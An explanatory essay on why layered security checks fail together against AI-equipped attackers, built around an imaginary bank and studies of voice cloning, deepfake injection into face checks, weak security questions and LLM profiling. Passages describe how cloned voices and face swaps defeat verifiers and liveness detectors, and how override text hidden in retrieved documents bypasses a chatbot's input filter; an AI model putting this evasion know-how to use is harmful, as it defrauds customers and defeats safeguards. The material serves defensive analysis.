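# When supposedly independent safeguards fail together against a capable AI adversary

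## Layered checks and the assumption that they fail independently

Defence in depth means protecting something with several imperfect safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. Nuclear engineers, banks and computer security teams all use it, and AI developers have adopted it more recently. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a threat gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, credit this picture to James Reason and note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both name defence in depth in their safety plans. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each stop only some infections but together cut the risk substantially.

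Banks rely on the same idea to tell customers from impostors. In *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems* (2021), the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the US bank regulators, describes layered security as "designed to compensate for potential weaknesses in any one control". Copied voices and faces have made that advice more urgent. According to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, a third of 125 executives surveyed in spring 2025 reported deepfake attacks and had adjusted their processes. The article recommends combining voice or video checks with a PIN or security question and monitoring of how the customer types or swipes. Jim Mortensen, a fraud adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told the outlet that layering "ups the level of difficulty for the fraudster". It does,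 but how much harder it makes fraud depends on whether the checks fail independently, an assumption that people who recommend layering seldom test.

### A bank with four checks

A check, or layer, is one safeguard in a series, and an attacker must get past all of them. A check's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through. The joint miss rate is the share that gets past every check, and it matters most to the bank because those attacks succeed.

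An imaginary bank serves its customers by phone and app. Before it moves any money, it runs a voice check, which compares the caller with a stored sample, and a face check, which compares a live image with the photograph on file. It also asks questions that only the real customer should be able to answer, then compares typing, navigation and spending with the customer's past behaviour. In this example, which uses invented figures, the bank tested each check separately against impostors, and the checks missed 20%, 10%, 40% and 25% of them, respectively.

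No bank would trust any of those checks alone. If they fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all four is 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. The table follows 1,000 impostors through the four checks, first assuming independence and then assuming the worst case that the same miss rates allow.

| Check | Miss rate | Impostors left if the checks fail independently | Impostors left if the misses overlap as much as possible |
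|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 20% | 200 | 200 |
| Face | 10% | 20 | 100 |
| Knowledge questions | 40% | 8 | 100 |
| Behavioural monitoring | 25% | 2 | 100 |

The same calculation appears in writing about AI systems. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) complain that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", then calculate an answer using their own illustrative figures. In their example, an attacker types text meant to override a chatbot's instructions. If the model refuses 60% of such attempts, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, then 6% get through all three.

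A check's miss rate depends on the mix of attacks it faces. In their example, when the attacker hides the text in a document that the chatbot later retrieves, the text never passes through the input filter, and adding that filter lowers the success rate only from 80% to 76%. Similarly, the 20% miss rate for the bank's voice check applies to the impostors in the bank's test, and better-equipped impostors would produce a different figure.

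### What the multiplication assumes

After the voice check, 200 impostors remain. The multiplication is correct only if the face check stops 90% of them, the same share it stopped in its own test. But these 200 were all good enough to beat the voice check. If whatever made them good at faking voices also makes them good at faking faces, the face check will stop fewer than 90% of them, and the same problem recurs at each later check.

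Checks fail independently when learning that an attack got past some of them gives no information about whether it will get past the others. Their joint miss rate then equals the product of their separate miss rates. Correlation measures departure from independence. For two checks, it is written φ (phi) and is 0 when their misses are independent, positive when an attack that beats one check is more likely than average to beat the other, and negative when it is less likely.

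However much the checks' failures overlap, the joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest single miss rate, which here is the face check's 10%. The face check stops 900 of the 1,000 impostors whatever the other checks do, so at most 100 can get past all four. All 100 get through if each of them also beats the other three checks. In that case the other three stop none of the impostors the face check missed, and 1 attack in 10 succeeds, fifty times the 1 in 500 the bank expected.

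The four separate tests would give the same results in both cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, make this point about intrusion detectors, the programs that watch a network for attacks. They argue that evaluating each detector in a pair separately is not enough to evaluate the pair. They also observe that layers can do better together than they would if they failed independently. The bank's misses add up to 950 in 1,000, so in principle they could fall on 950 different impostors, and no impostor would get past more than one check. A designer can aim for this by making each layer strong where the others are weak, but an attacker who prepares for all the layers makes their misses more likely to overlap.

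Adding layers widens the gap between the failure rates under full independence and perfect correlation. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. In the correlated case, a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be ten times safer than all ten together.

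Part of the trouble is that "independent" has several meanings. Littlewood and Strigini recall that early writers on fault-tolerant software had "independent" teams build "independent" versions of a program, hoping that the versions would fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition. If versions did fail independently in that sense, two that each failed once in a thousand demands would fail together once in a million, but Littlewood and Strigini call such claims "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's classic experiment, in which separately written programs for one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Programs written by AI models behave much the same way.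 The paper cites work by Nogueira and colleagues on twelve models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs captured less than half of the reliability gain that independence would have given.

If a bank buys its four checks from four vendors, the checks are independent in the everyday sense. To find out whether their failures are statistically independent, the bank needs records of how several checks performed against the same attacks.

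Nuclear engineers treat redundancy and independence as separate principles. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes redundancy as having backups, and says independence is meant to prevent "common cause failures" from overcoming several layers at once. A common cause is a single condition that makes several checks fail in the same attempt. Even a rare one can account for most of the cases in which every check fails. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, makes this argument for two barriers. To see the same effect in the imaginary bank, suppose that 1 impostor in 100 has something that defeats all four checks, that the checks fail independently against everyone else, and that each check's overall miss rate stays the same. The joint miss rate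 rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and that 1 in 100 accounts for 1 percentage point of it.

Defenses built from many weak checks lose the most protection when the checks don't fail independently. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) starts with independent layers and finds that the number defenders need grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. If each check misses 10% of attackers, a tenfold rise in attackers requires roughly one more check. Lohn then adds a dependence factor, which multiplies the joint miss rate once for every layer after the first. With a factor of 2, the joint miss rate is twice what independence predicts for two layers and eight times for four, so adding layers becomes a poor substitute for using better ones.

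Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities can describe deliberate attacks as well as floods and power cuts. Criminals choose what they do, and their intentions explain how a failure comes about, but the system's owner still can't tell which attack will come next, or when. They accept that the numbers may be hard to get. A one-off attack by a hostile government leaves almost nothing to extrapolate from. Attacks by a large number of vandals provide plenty of data, and everyday bank fraud is closer to this case.

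Correlated checks can still be worth having. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that a second check helps whenever it blocks anything the first lets in. Correlation shrinks that gain without removing it. The paper, which covers safeguards around language models, found stacking recommended throughout the security literature but no measurement of whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs. If the bank sets its transfer limits and fraud reserves by the 0.2% figure, an error of five or fifty times is expensive.

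### Checks in series and alternative routes

All of this arithmetic applies to checks in series, where the attacker must pass every one. Most systems also have alternative routes, where passing one is enough. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) shows the distinction in a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. Some steps are joined by AND because the attacker needs all of them. For example, to overhear the combination of a safe, a thief must listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it. Alternatives, such as cutting the safe open instead, are joined by OR. The cost of an AND is the total cost of its steps, while the cost of an OR is that of its cheapest branch.

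Nearly every remote service offers account recovery as an alternative to the usual login, because customers lose phones and forget passwords. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, recognises four general methods: recovery codes the customer saved earlier, codes sent to a known address, codes sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity proofing. Each method lets the person who completes it add new authenticators (passwords, devices or keys) to the account, so an impostor who succeeds can then log in as the customer. The guidelines require the service to notify the real customer of every recovery, which may expose the fraud but doesn't by itself stop it.

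Suppose the bank's recovery route misses 5% of impostors (another invented figure) and gives direct access to the customer's money. An impostor who chooses it succeeds 1 time in 20, and adding a fifth or sixth check to the main route doesn't lower that rate. If behavioural monitoring still applies after recovery, the impostor must also get past that check, but still bypasses the others.

Account recovery can also have the same weaknesses as the checks it bypasses. FFIEC warns that attackers have frequently talked call-centre and help-desk staff into resetting passwords, and the controls it lists for such resets include voice recognition and video chat. An attacker who has cloned a voice or face to pass the main checks could use it here too.

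The engineering literature often uses "series" in the opposite sense. In reliability engineering, a series system fails as soon as any component fails, and the bank's four checks would count as a parallel arrangement.

Schneier's rule for AND steps adds up their costs, which assumes that the attacker pays for each step separately, much as multiplying miss rates assumes that the checks fail independently. But an attacker who uses one collection of tools to produce a voice, a face and a set of plausible answers pays for much of it only once.

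### Who the adversary is

A capable AI adversary is an attacker whose use of AI threatens several checks in the same attempt. The most familiar case is a criminal who uses generative models, which produce text, sound and images, to imitate a specific customer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication, and American Banker reports that journalists got past banks' voice checks with cloned voices as early as 2023. These accounts are good evidence about one check, but they don't show how often the same attacker would also get past the other three.

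The criminal may hand the work to an AI agent that places the calls, answers the questions and tries again without a person directing each step. Repeated attempts matter even when the joint miss rate is low. If that rate is 1 in 500 and attempts succeed or fail independently, 500 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

The term also covers someone who attacks an AI model's own safeguards to make it produce something its developer has forbidden. The checks here are filters on the model's inputs and outputs, separate models that judge whether a request is harmful, and detectors that read the model's internal activity. The attacker may also be a model. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, an AI model rewrote its own prompts until they got through. The defender again multiplies the checks' miss rates, assuming that they fail independently. Researchers can also put one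 prompt to every safeguard and record which ones miss it, which a bank can rarely do with a real fraud attempt that its first check has already stopped.

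## Voice and face checks against synthetic speech and video

In the imaginary bank's tests, the voice check missed 20% of impostors and the face check missed 10%. Real voice and face products each contain several smaller checks, each stopping a particular kind of fake. The chance that both products fail together depends on what an impostor needs to beat those smaller checks.

### How a voice check works

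A voice check, or speaker verification, begins with enrolment. The customer records a short sample of speech, and a neural network converts it into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds. Developers train the network on recordings of many speakers until it produces similar voiceprints for recordings of the same person and dissimilar ones for recordings of different people.

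When someone later phones and claims to be the customer, the network makes a voiceprint of the new recording and the system calculates how similar the two are. A common measure is cosine similarity, which treats each voiceprint as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two voiceprints, a · b is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The system accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

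Real customers don't score exactly 1, because people catch colds, call from noisy streets and use different words each time. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for two genuine recordings of one speaker. A threshold close to 1 would lock out nearly everyone, so engineers set it lower and test how often a stranger's voice scores above it.

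A good clone passes because of the same tolerance. The network has learned to ignore differences unrelated to who is speaking, and its training doesn't teach it to tell a living voice from a synthetic one. Developers train cloning models to reproduce the features that distinguish one speaker from another, which are the features a voiceprint records. The strangers in the engineers' tests weren't trying to sound like the customer, so a threshold that rejects them may not reject an attacker who is.

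A separate detector for synthetic speech can cover this gap. It ignores who is speaking and looks for traces that speech generators leave in the sound, such as small breaks in the phase of the sound wave. In principle, the voiceprint comparison catches a thief who gets past the detector by speaking in their own voice, and the detector, if it works, catches a clone of the customer's voice that passes the comparison.

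Older attacks replayed a recording of the customer, which is little use if the bank asks the caller to say something new. Synthetic speech removes that obstacle, as *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) points out, because the attacker can produce any sentence in the customer's voice.

### Cloned voices in tests

Hong and colleagues tested a verifier and a detector. They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. Two of the systems read typed text aloud, and the third converts one person's speech into another's voice. The team set the verifier's threshold to accept only 1 in 10,000 ordinary impostors. It accepted 43%, 56% and 83% of the clones, depending on which system made them. The verifier's miss rate therefore ranged from 0.01% to 83%, depending on the type of attacker.

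Raising the threshold wouldn't have helped much. The clones' average scores ran from 0.56 to 0.68, which overlaps the range for genuine recordings, so a threshold high enough to stop most of the best clones would also have rejected many real customers.

The paper's abstract mentions commercial systems, but the team tested a research verifier that it had trained itself. A criminal also couldn't find twenty minutes of speech for most bank customers, although some cloning systems listed in the paper need only half a minute to two minutes. The result is best read as showing how a well-prepared attacker fares against a verifier with no detector behind it. A bank's own product could do better or worse.

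Hong and colleagues report that the detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on voice clones from the three systems used in its training, with speakers who were not in the training data. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where the share of fake speech the detector accepts equals the share of genuine speech it rejects. The team then assembled 326 new clips, 169 of them synthetic and made with eight speech generators that were not used in training, and the rate rose to 24.84%.

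At that setting, the detector lets through a quarter of the fakes and flags a quarter of the real speakers as fake. No bank could turn away a quarter of its callers, so it would have to make the detector more lenient, which would let through more than a quarter of the fakes. Other changes did less lasting damage. The equal error rate stayed below 5% on two sets of English recordings. Background noise pushed it up to 16%, but training on noisy speech brought it down to 2.55%. An unfamiliar generator is harder to prepare for because the defender may have no examples of its output, and Hong and colleagues observe that attackers can pick a new one faster than defenders can retrain.

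The researchers didn't report how many clones would get past both the verifier and the detector. If the two fail independently, multiplying the verifier's worst miss rate by the detector's 24.84% miss rate against unfamiliar generators gives a joint miss rate of about 21%. If their misses overlap as much as possible, the joint rate is about 25%. The two figures are close because the verifier stops few clones, so the detector provides nearly all the protection. Against familiar generators, the same multiplication gives about 0.7%, so the voice check's effectiveness depends mostly on whether the attacker's generator is new to it.

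There is some reason to expect these checks to fail on the same speech. Many of the detector failures the team inspected came from recent generators that produce natural rhythm and breathing. Speech with those qualities might well score higher with a verifier too, and would probably sound more convincing to a person.

### How a remote face check works

A face check on a new customer usually has three parts, which *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) describes as document validation, face recognition and presentation attack detection, the standard name for most of what vendors call liveness detection. The customer first photographs an identity document, and software judges whether it is genuine. The customer then takes a selfie or a short video, and a face matcher compares it with the portrait on the document,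 typically by turning both images into lists of numbers and applying a threshold to their similarity, much as a voice check does. Finally, liveness detection tests whether the face belongs to a living person present at the camera.

A returning customer can usually skip the identity document because the bank has a photograph on file. The customer needs the document again if they lose access and the recovery process repeats the original identity proofing.

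The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested all three parts in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Each part had its own track, and most measures had two standards, a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal". DHS published the results in 2026 without naming the vendors, though several have since identified themselves.

Document validation was the weakest part. According to the trade publication Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, seven systems examined documents from Maryland and California along with fraudulent ones. One system met the security target and a different one met the usability target. When document validation fails, face matching and liveness detection may not help. If a forged document carries the impostor's own photograph, the face matcher compares two images of the same person, and the liveness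 detector correctly reports a living person.

Face matching was much stronger. DHS tested 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met every threshold and five met every goal, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But when DHS compared people with impostors from similar demographic groups, the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher than with random impostors, and only seven of the 16 kept it to an acceptable level. These impostors looked more like the people they were compared with, but they used no AI. As with voice, a miss rate measured against random strangers is a poor guide to how often a system will miss an attacker who has chosen or made a likeness.

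The matcher and the liveness detector are meant to cover each other's weaknesses, and they do so against simple attacks. The table shows how each is expected to perform against four kinds of attack.

| What the impostor uses | Face match | Liveness detection |
|---|---|---|
| Own face, live at the camera | Usually stops it | Lets it through |
| Own face, with a forged document that carries the same face | Lets it through | Lets it through |
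| Photo, screen or mask of the customer, shown to the camera | Often lets it through | Should stop it |
| Generated video of the customer, fed in behind the camera | Often lets it through | May have nothing to detect |

The liveness check fails against an impostor showing their own face, and the face match fails against a photograph of the victim held up to the camera. Littlewood and Strigini said that safeguards that fail on different attacks like this could do better than independent ones. A convincing generated video can beat both checks. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes an attacker who has obtained a document with the victim's portrait and generates live video from it. The attacker is then copying the same portrait that the bank uses as its reference, so a more accurate copy matches the reference more closely.

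Face checks depend mostly on liveness detection, because anyone can photograph a face. Schuckers (2025) quotes a 2001 article by Denning on this point: "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts." A stolen photograph is harmless only if the check can tell it from a live face.

### Liveness detection against fakes shown to the camera

A presentation attack is a fake shown or played to a real camera or microphone. Fake faces are usually presented using printed photographs, screens or masks. Passive liveness detection analyses an image or video without requiring the user to do anything, while active detection requires an action such as blinking or turning the head.

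RIVR tested 12 passive and six active liveness detection systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the passive systems met at least the minimum standard for accepting genuine users, but only one of the 12 met the minimum standard for stopping attacks. That system, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Only two others came close to the standard for stopping attacks.

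Three of the six active systems met at least the minimum standard for stopping attacks. One of them missed no attacks but turned away about 6% of genuine users. Another, from Idemia Public Security, missed 3.3% of attacks and turned away 4.8% of genuine users, and its checks took 23 seconds on average. A miss rate of zero is more reassuring when a system has faced more attacks, but Biometric Update doesn't give the number. A system that stops all of 100 attacks could still have a true miss rate of about 3%.

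Paravision's product chief told the outlet that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option. One success among 12 shows that a passive system can do well, but it is weak evidence for a claim about passive systems in general. Vendors also tend to announce their best results. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the company Aware says that its active system blocked every attack in two of DHS's attack classes and its passive system blocked every attack in a third. A bank choosing one of these products would need its results for all three classes.

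An earlier DHS test produced the same spread. One system missed 88% of screen and printout attacks while the median missed 2%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. A bank that uses a typical miss rate for "liveness detection" to calculate a joint miss rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of 40, even if its checks fail independently.

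Liveness detection also rejects some real customers, and how many depends on the conditions. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers in September 2024, measuring only how often the systems rejected genuine people. With office lighting and staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine kept rejections below 3% on all three phones. Four did so when volunteers took the pictures themselves with an automatic app, and only one did in dim light. Another system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people on one phone in dim light.

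The vendors had configured these systems to reject 1% of genuine users. A bank that finds its product rejecting far more will be tempted to relax the threshold, which lets more fakes through, or to send rejected customers to a call centre or recovery route, which an impostor can also use. A miss rate measured in a well-lit laboratory may not hold after either change.

### Injection attacks

An injection attack feeds the fake directly into the data stream, bypassing the real sensor. In a genuine session, as *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes it, a physical camera films the user and sends the images to the liveness system. In an injected session, software imitates the camera and supplies either a video prepared earlier or a live face swap, in which the attacker's movements control an image of the customer's face.

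*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) explains that attackers use injection because showing a fake on a screen degrades the picture, and good liveness detectors easily recognise screens. Carta directs a testing laboratory and edited the European specification on injection attacks. A detector that looks for screen glare, paper texture or mask edges finds none in an injected video, because no screen, paper or mask was used. Even a zero miss rate against presentation attacks would therefore not show how well the detector catches injection. It may still catch traces left by the video generator, but that ability needs a separate test.

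This is largely a problem for remote checks. *Face Deepfakes* (2025) notes that deepfakes have difficulty fooling the systems at border crossings, where the authorities control the camera. In a remote bank check, the customer uses their own phone or computer. Carta also lists voice recognition among the systems open to injection, and in an ordinary phone call the bank doesn't control the microphone.

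Carta sorts the defences into those that look for a false route, such as software posing as a camera, and those that look for a false picture. The distinction matters for joint failure because a better face generator makes the false picture harder to catch but doesn't by itself make the false camera harder to catch. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) recommends moving towards route checks for this reason. It describes an assessment of commercial liveness services, which often tested whether the user had performed the requested action and paid less attention to where the video came from. A live face swap can pass that test because the borrowed face turns when the attacker turns their own head.

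ISO/IEC 30107 covers presentation attacks, while a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, published in November 2024, covers injection attacks. Before then, buyers had no common way to compare vendors' injection defences, according to a Gartner analyst cited in ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. Testing under the specification does not cover presentation attacks, according to the standards body SIS's catalogue entry, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026). A vendor can therefore hold a certificate for one kind of attack without any evidence that its product resists the other. NIST also lists injection as a separate threat, though the countermeasures it lists include active and passive liveness detection.

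Testing under CEN/TS 18099 is still new. The US laboratory iBeta has begun to offer it, according to *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*, a sponsored article in Biometric Update. Carta describes a method in which testers look for an attack that works, try to reproduce it and then rate it. The specification has three levels, which differ in the number of attacks and days of testing. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the results may be hard to use in a calculation. The bank would need to multiply the share of criminals' attacks that would succeed, and the tests aren't designed to estimate that share.

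The best recent evidence for an actual miss rate comes from a small study. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) presents a face check that combines passive detectors with random gestures, and tests it in 108 live sessions. Six volunteers each recorded six genuine sessions and 12 in which they injected a face swap, using two programs and 24 borrowed identities in all. The check missed 2 of the 72 attacks (2.8%) and wrongly rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (11.1%). With so few attacks, the true miss rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The researchers also left out sessions that ran out of time, and they ran the attacks themselves, whereas a criminal would have had more reason to persist.

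Firc and colleagues compared one passive detector's performance when users held still and when they moved. They measured it by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine session. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The detector's AUC was 0.878 when users held still and 0.988 when they moved. A gesture no longer proves that a real face performed it, but it can put the face in positions where face-swapping software makes visible mistakes. This partly answers the criticism in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, because challenges can still be useful if the system examines the picture as well as the action.

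Covering part of the face with a hand worked poorly against one of the two programs, with an AUC of 0.840 compared with 0.910 for holding still. The researchers think this may be because they ran that program with a feature that keeps hands and other objects in front of the face intact, but they didn't test it with the feature off. A bank could therefore place too much trust in a gesture that exposed older fakes.

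Attack sessions took longer than genuine ones to pass for all six volunteers, by a median of 1 second. This delay best separated attacks from genuine sessions when the user had to cover part of the face, the task in which the picture gave the weakest evidence. However, part of the delay came from the computers and software used in the experiment, and Firc and colleagues warn that each organisation would have to do its own calibration. Faster face-swapping could also eliminate the delay.

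### Detectors outside the laboratory

Firc and colleagues used detectors that hadn't been trained on either face-swap program, which makes their result more realistic than most. Developers usually report accuracy on the kinds of fakes their detectors were trained on, and the jump from 0.83% to 24.84% in the voice experiment shows how poorly that can predict accuracy on new kinds.

Governments have started to test deepfake detectors more systematically, but have few results so far. In February 2026, the UK government announced a framework for evaluating these detectors, developed with Microsoft and other companies (*Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*). A UK government case study says the tests cover impersonation and fraud and will set new standards for industry once they are complete. *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study published in March by the UK's technology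 department, DSIT, says the technology "remains in its early stages". CEPIC's summary of the study, *Deepfake detection in the UK*, says a lack of standard tests and good training data is slowing adoption.

DHS is also adding deepfake detection and harder datasets to the next round of its own programme, RIVR-2, and plans to publish vendors' names with their results in RIVR-3 (Singal, 2026, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*). Named results would let a bank look up the product it has bought. At present, the bank has to rely on the vendor to say which anonymous entry was its own, and vendors with poor results have little reason to do so.

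### People as a check

Many organisations treat staff as another safeguard, because an employee might notice that something sounds wrong even if the software accepts the caller.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), citing a 2024 study by Barrington and colleagues, reports that even trained people do barely better than chance at detecting short cloned voice clips. Detecting a cloned voice on a real phone call could be easier, because a long conversation gives an employee more to notice than a short clip does. It could also be harder, because someone who takes hundreds of genuine calls a week isn't expecting a fake, while participants in a detection experiment presumably are.

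Recognising a person is also a different task from detecting a machine. A bank's call-centre worker has usually never met the customer and can only judge whether the voice sounds human. An employee who gets a call from the boss can compare the voice with one they know, and a close match may make them less suspicious. Firc and colleagues mention the best-known example on video, a $25 million transfer after a call with a deepfake of a company's chief financial officer. The case shows that such calls can work, but not how often, because attempts that an employee stops are much less likely to make the news.

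An employee who listens for an odd voice is judging much the same thing as the voiceprint comparison and the synthetic-speech detector. Speech that passes both software checks is more likely than average to fool a person too, so listening may help least against the attacks that get that far. An employee may also notice that the request itself is odd, which is evidence that doesn't depend on how the voice sounds.

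### Voice and face in the same attempt

None of these experiments attacked a voice check and a face check in the same attempt. Hong et al. used only speech, while RIVR and Firc et al. tested only faces and documents. RIVR also tested document validation, face matching and liveness detection in separate tracks, so its results don't give a joint miss rate even for the three parts of a single face check.

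The published figures can still show how much the missing measurement matters. Suppose a voice check misses 21% of clones, as the calculation from the Hong experiment suggested for an unfamiliar generator, and a face check misses 2.8% of injected face swaps, as in the Firc experiment. If the two checks fail independently, about 0.6% of attackers get past both. If everyone who beats the face check also beats the voice check, 2.8% get past both, nearly five times as many. The two experiments involved different people, attackers and equipment, so neither combined result is an estimate for a real bank.

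The joint miss rate calculated by treating the two checks as independent is probably too low for an equipped impostor, an attacker able to imitate the target convincingly on every check that judges resemblance. Hong and colleagues point out that social media, podcasts and public speeches contain enough of many people's speech to clone their voices, and Firc and colleagues note that one public photograph is enough for a live face swap. A customer who has posted a long video of themselves talking has given attackers the material for both. To find out how much this raises the joint miss rate, testers would have to attack both checks with a voice and a face cloned from the same person and record which attempts got past each check.

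## Knowledge and behaviour checks against generated answers and habits

The imaginary bank's other two checks, knowledge questions and behavioural monitoring, don't depend on how the customer looks or sounds. The questions missed 40% of impostors and the monitoring missed 25%. Both compare the person with information that a stranger isn't supposed to have, so their miss rates depend on how much an attacker can find out about the customer or convincingly make up.

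### Knowledge questions before generative AI

In a knowledge-based check, the customer sometimes supplies the answer in advance, such as the name of a first pet. Or the organisation takes the answer from credit or public records and asks, for example, which lender issued the customer's car loan. Questions drawn from records are called "out-of-wallet" questions because a thief with the customer's wallet wouldn't find the answers in it.

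The answers that customers choose for security questions were weak long before generative AI. In *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) studied the questions that AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo used for resetting email passwords. Acquaintances whom participants wouldn't have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of their answers. Trying the most popular answers revealed 13% of answers within five attempts, although many participants lived in the same area, which made their answers more alike. Participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months.

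*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Caron and colleagues, 2015) found similar problems in Google's records of real account recoveries. Some users had given false answers to make them harder to guess, but they tended to invent the same ones, which made guessing easier. *New Research* (Bursztein and Caron, 2015), a summary on Google's security blog, reports that a single guess, "pizza", matched the favourite food of 19.7% of English-speaking users. Legitimate users mostly could not answer harder questions, and only 9% could recall their frequent-flyer number.

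Google's researchers also estimated an attacker's chance of answering both questions if a site asked two together. With ten guesses, an attacker had a 6.9% chance of finding a user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of finding the father's middle name. The chance of finding both was 1%, the product of the two. That estimate is reasonable for an attacker who only tries popular answers, because knowing that someone was born in a large city is little help in guessing their father's middle name. It would be far too low for an attacker who has found the family's history online, where one page might contain both answers.

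Out-of-wallet questions failed on a large scale in 2015. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a website, Get Transcript, where taxpayers could download their tax records. Users had to confirm an email address, enter five pieces of personal information and then answer out-of-wallet questions. That May, the IRS (2015) said criminals had obtained Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses elsewhere and used them to get through these checks.

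The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration later audited the agency's response. Its report, *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals* (2016), gives the results of 224,688 attempts that the IRS had traced to suspicious email domains. Of these, 151,943 (68%) passed the personal information step, and 124,870 of those (82%) also passed the out-of-wallet questions, so more than half of all attempts succeeded.

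The out-of-wallet questions were meant to stop someone who had only a person's basic details, but they stopped just 18% of the attempts that reached them. Evidently, criminals who had one part of a person's records often had the rest. The figures don't show how strongly the two steps' misses were correlated, because the site never asked these questions in the 72,745 attempts that the earlier step stopped.

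TIGTA describes the whole arrangement as single-factor authentication, since passing it took only knowledge about the taxpayer and access to some email address. Security staff discovered the breach through a backlog of undeliverable confirmation emails, not through the questions. The IRS later estimated that strangers might have got into 724,000 accounts, according to TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen Electronic Authentication Process Controls* (2016). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the agency paid about $39 million in refunds on some 13,000 questionable returns filed after the breach, though real taxpayers may have filed some of them. NIST stopped accepting knowledge questions in 2017, but they remain widespread, according to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024).

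### What language models add

The attackers of 2015 relied on stolen data. Finding facts about one person by hand takes time, which used to protect customers whose accounts weren't worth the effort. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues that a language model could gather facts about a victim automatically and use them to guess passwords and security answers. Other researchers have since tested parts of this attack.

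Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how well an AI agent can assemble scattered facts. They gave it the names and main affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists and checked its findings by hand. Running on GPT-4o, the agent found about 70 facts per person in just over five minutes, and 92% of them were correct. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes, all correct. GPT-4o refused 30% of the requests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 3% and found more facts, with similar accuracy, in 21 minutes. The researchers estimated the cost at under $3 per person.

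The study used academics as a worst case because they leave an unusually full public record. Many of the facts were probably publications and job titles, which banks don't ask about.

People may reveal more about their childhoods and families when they write under a pseudonym. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can identify these writers. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to find each person on the web. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

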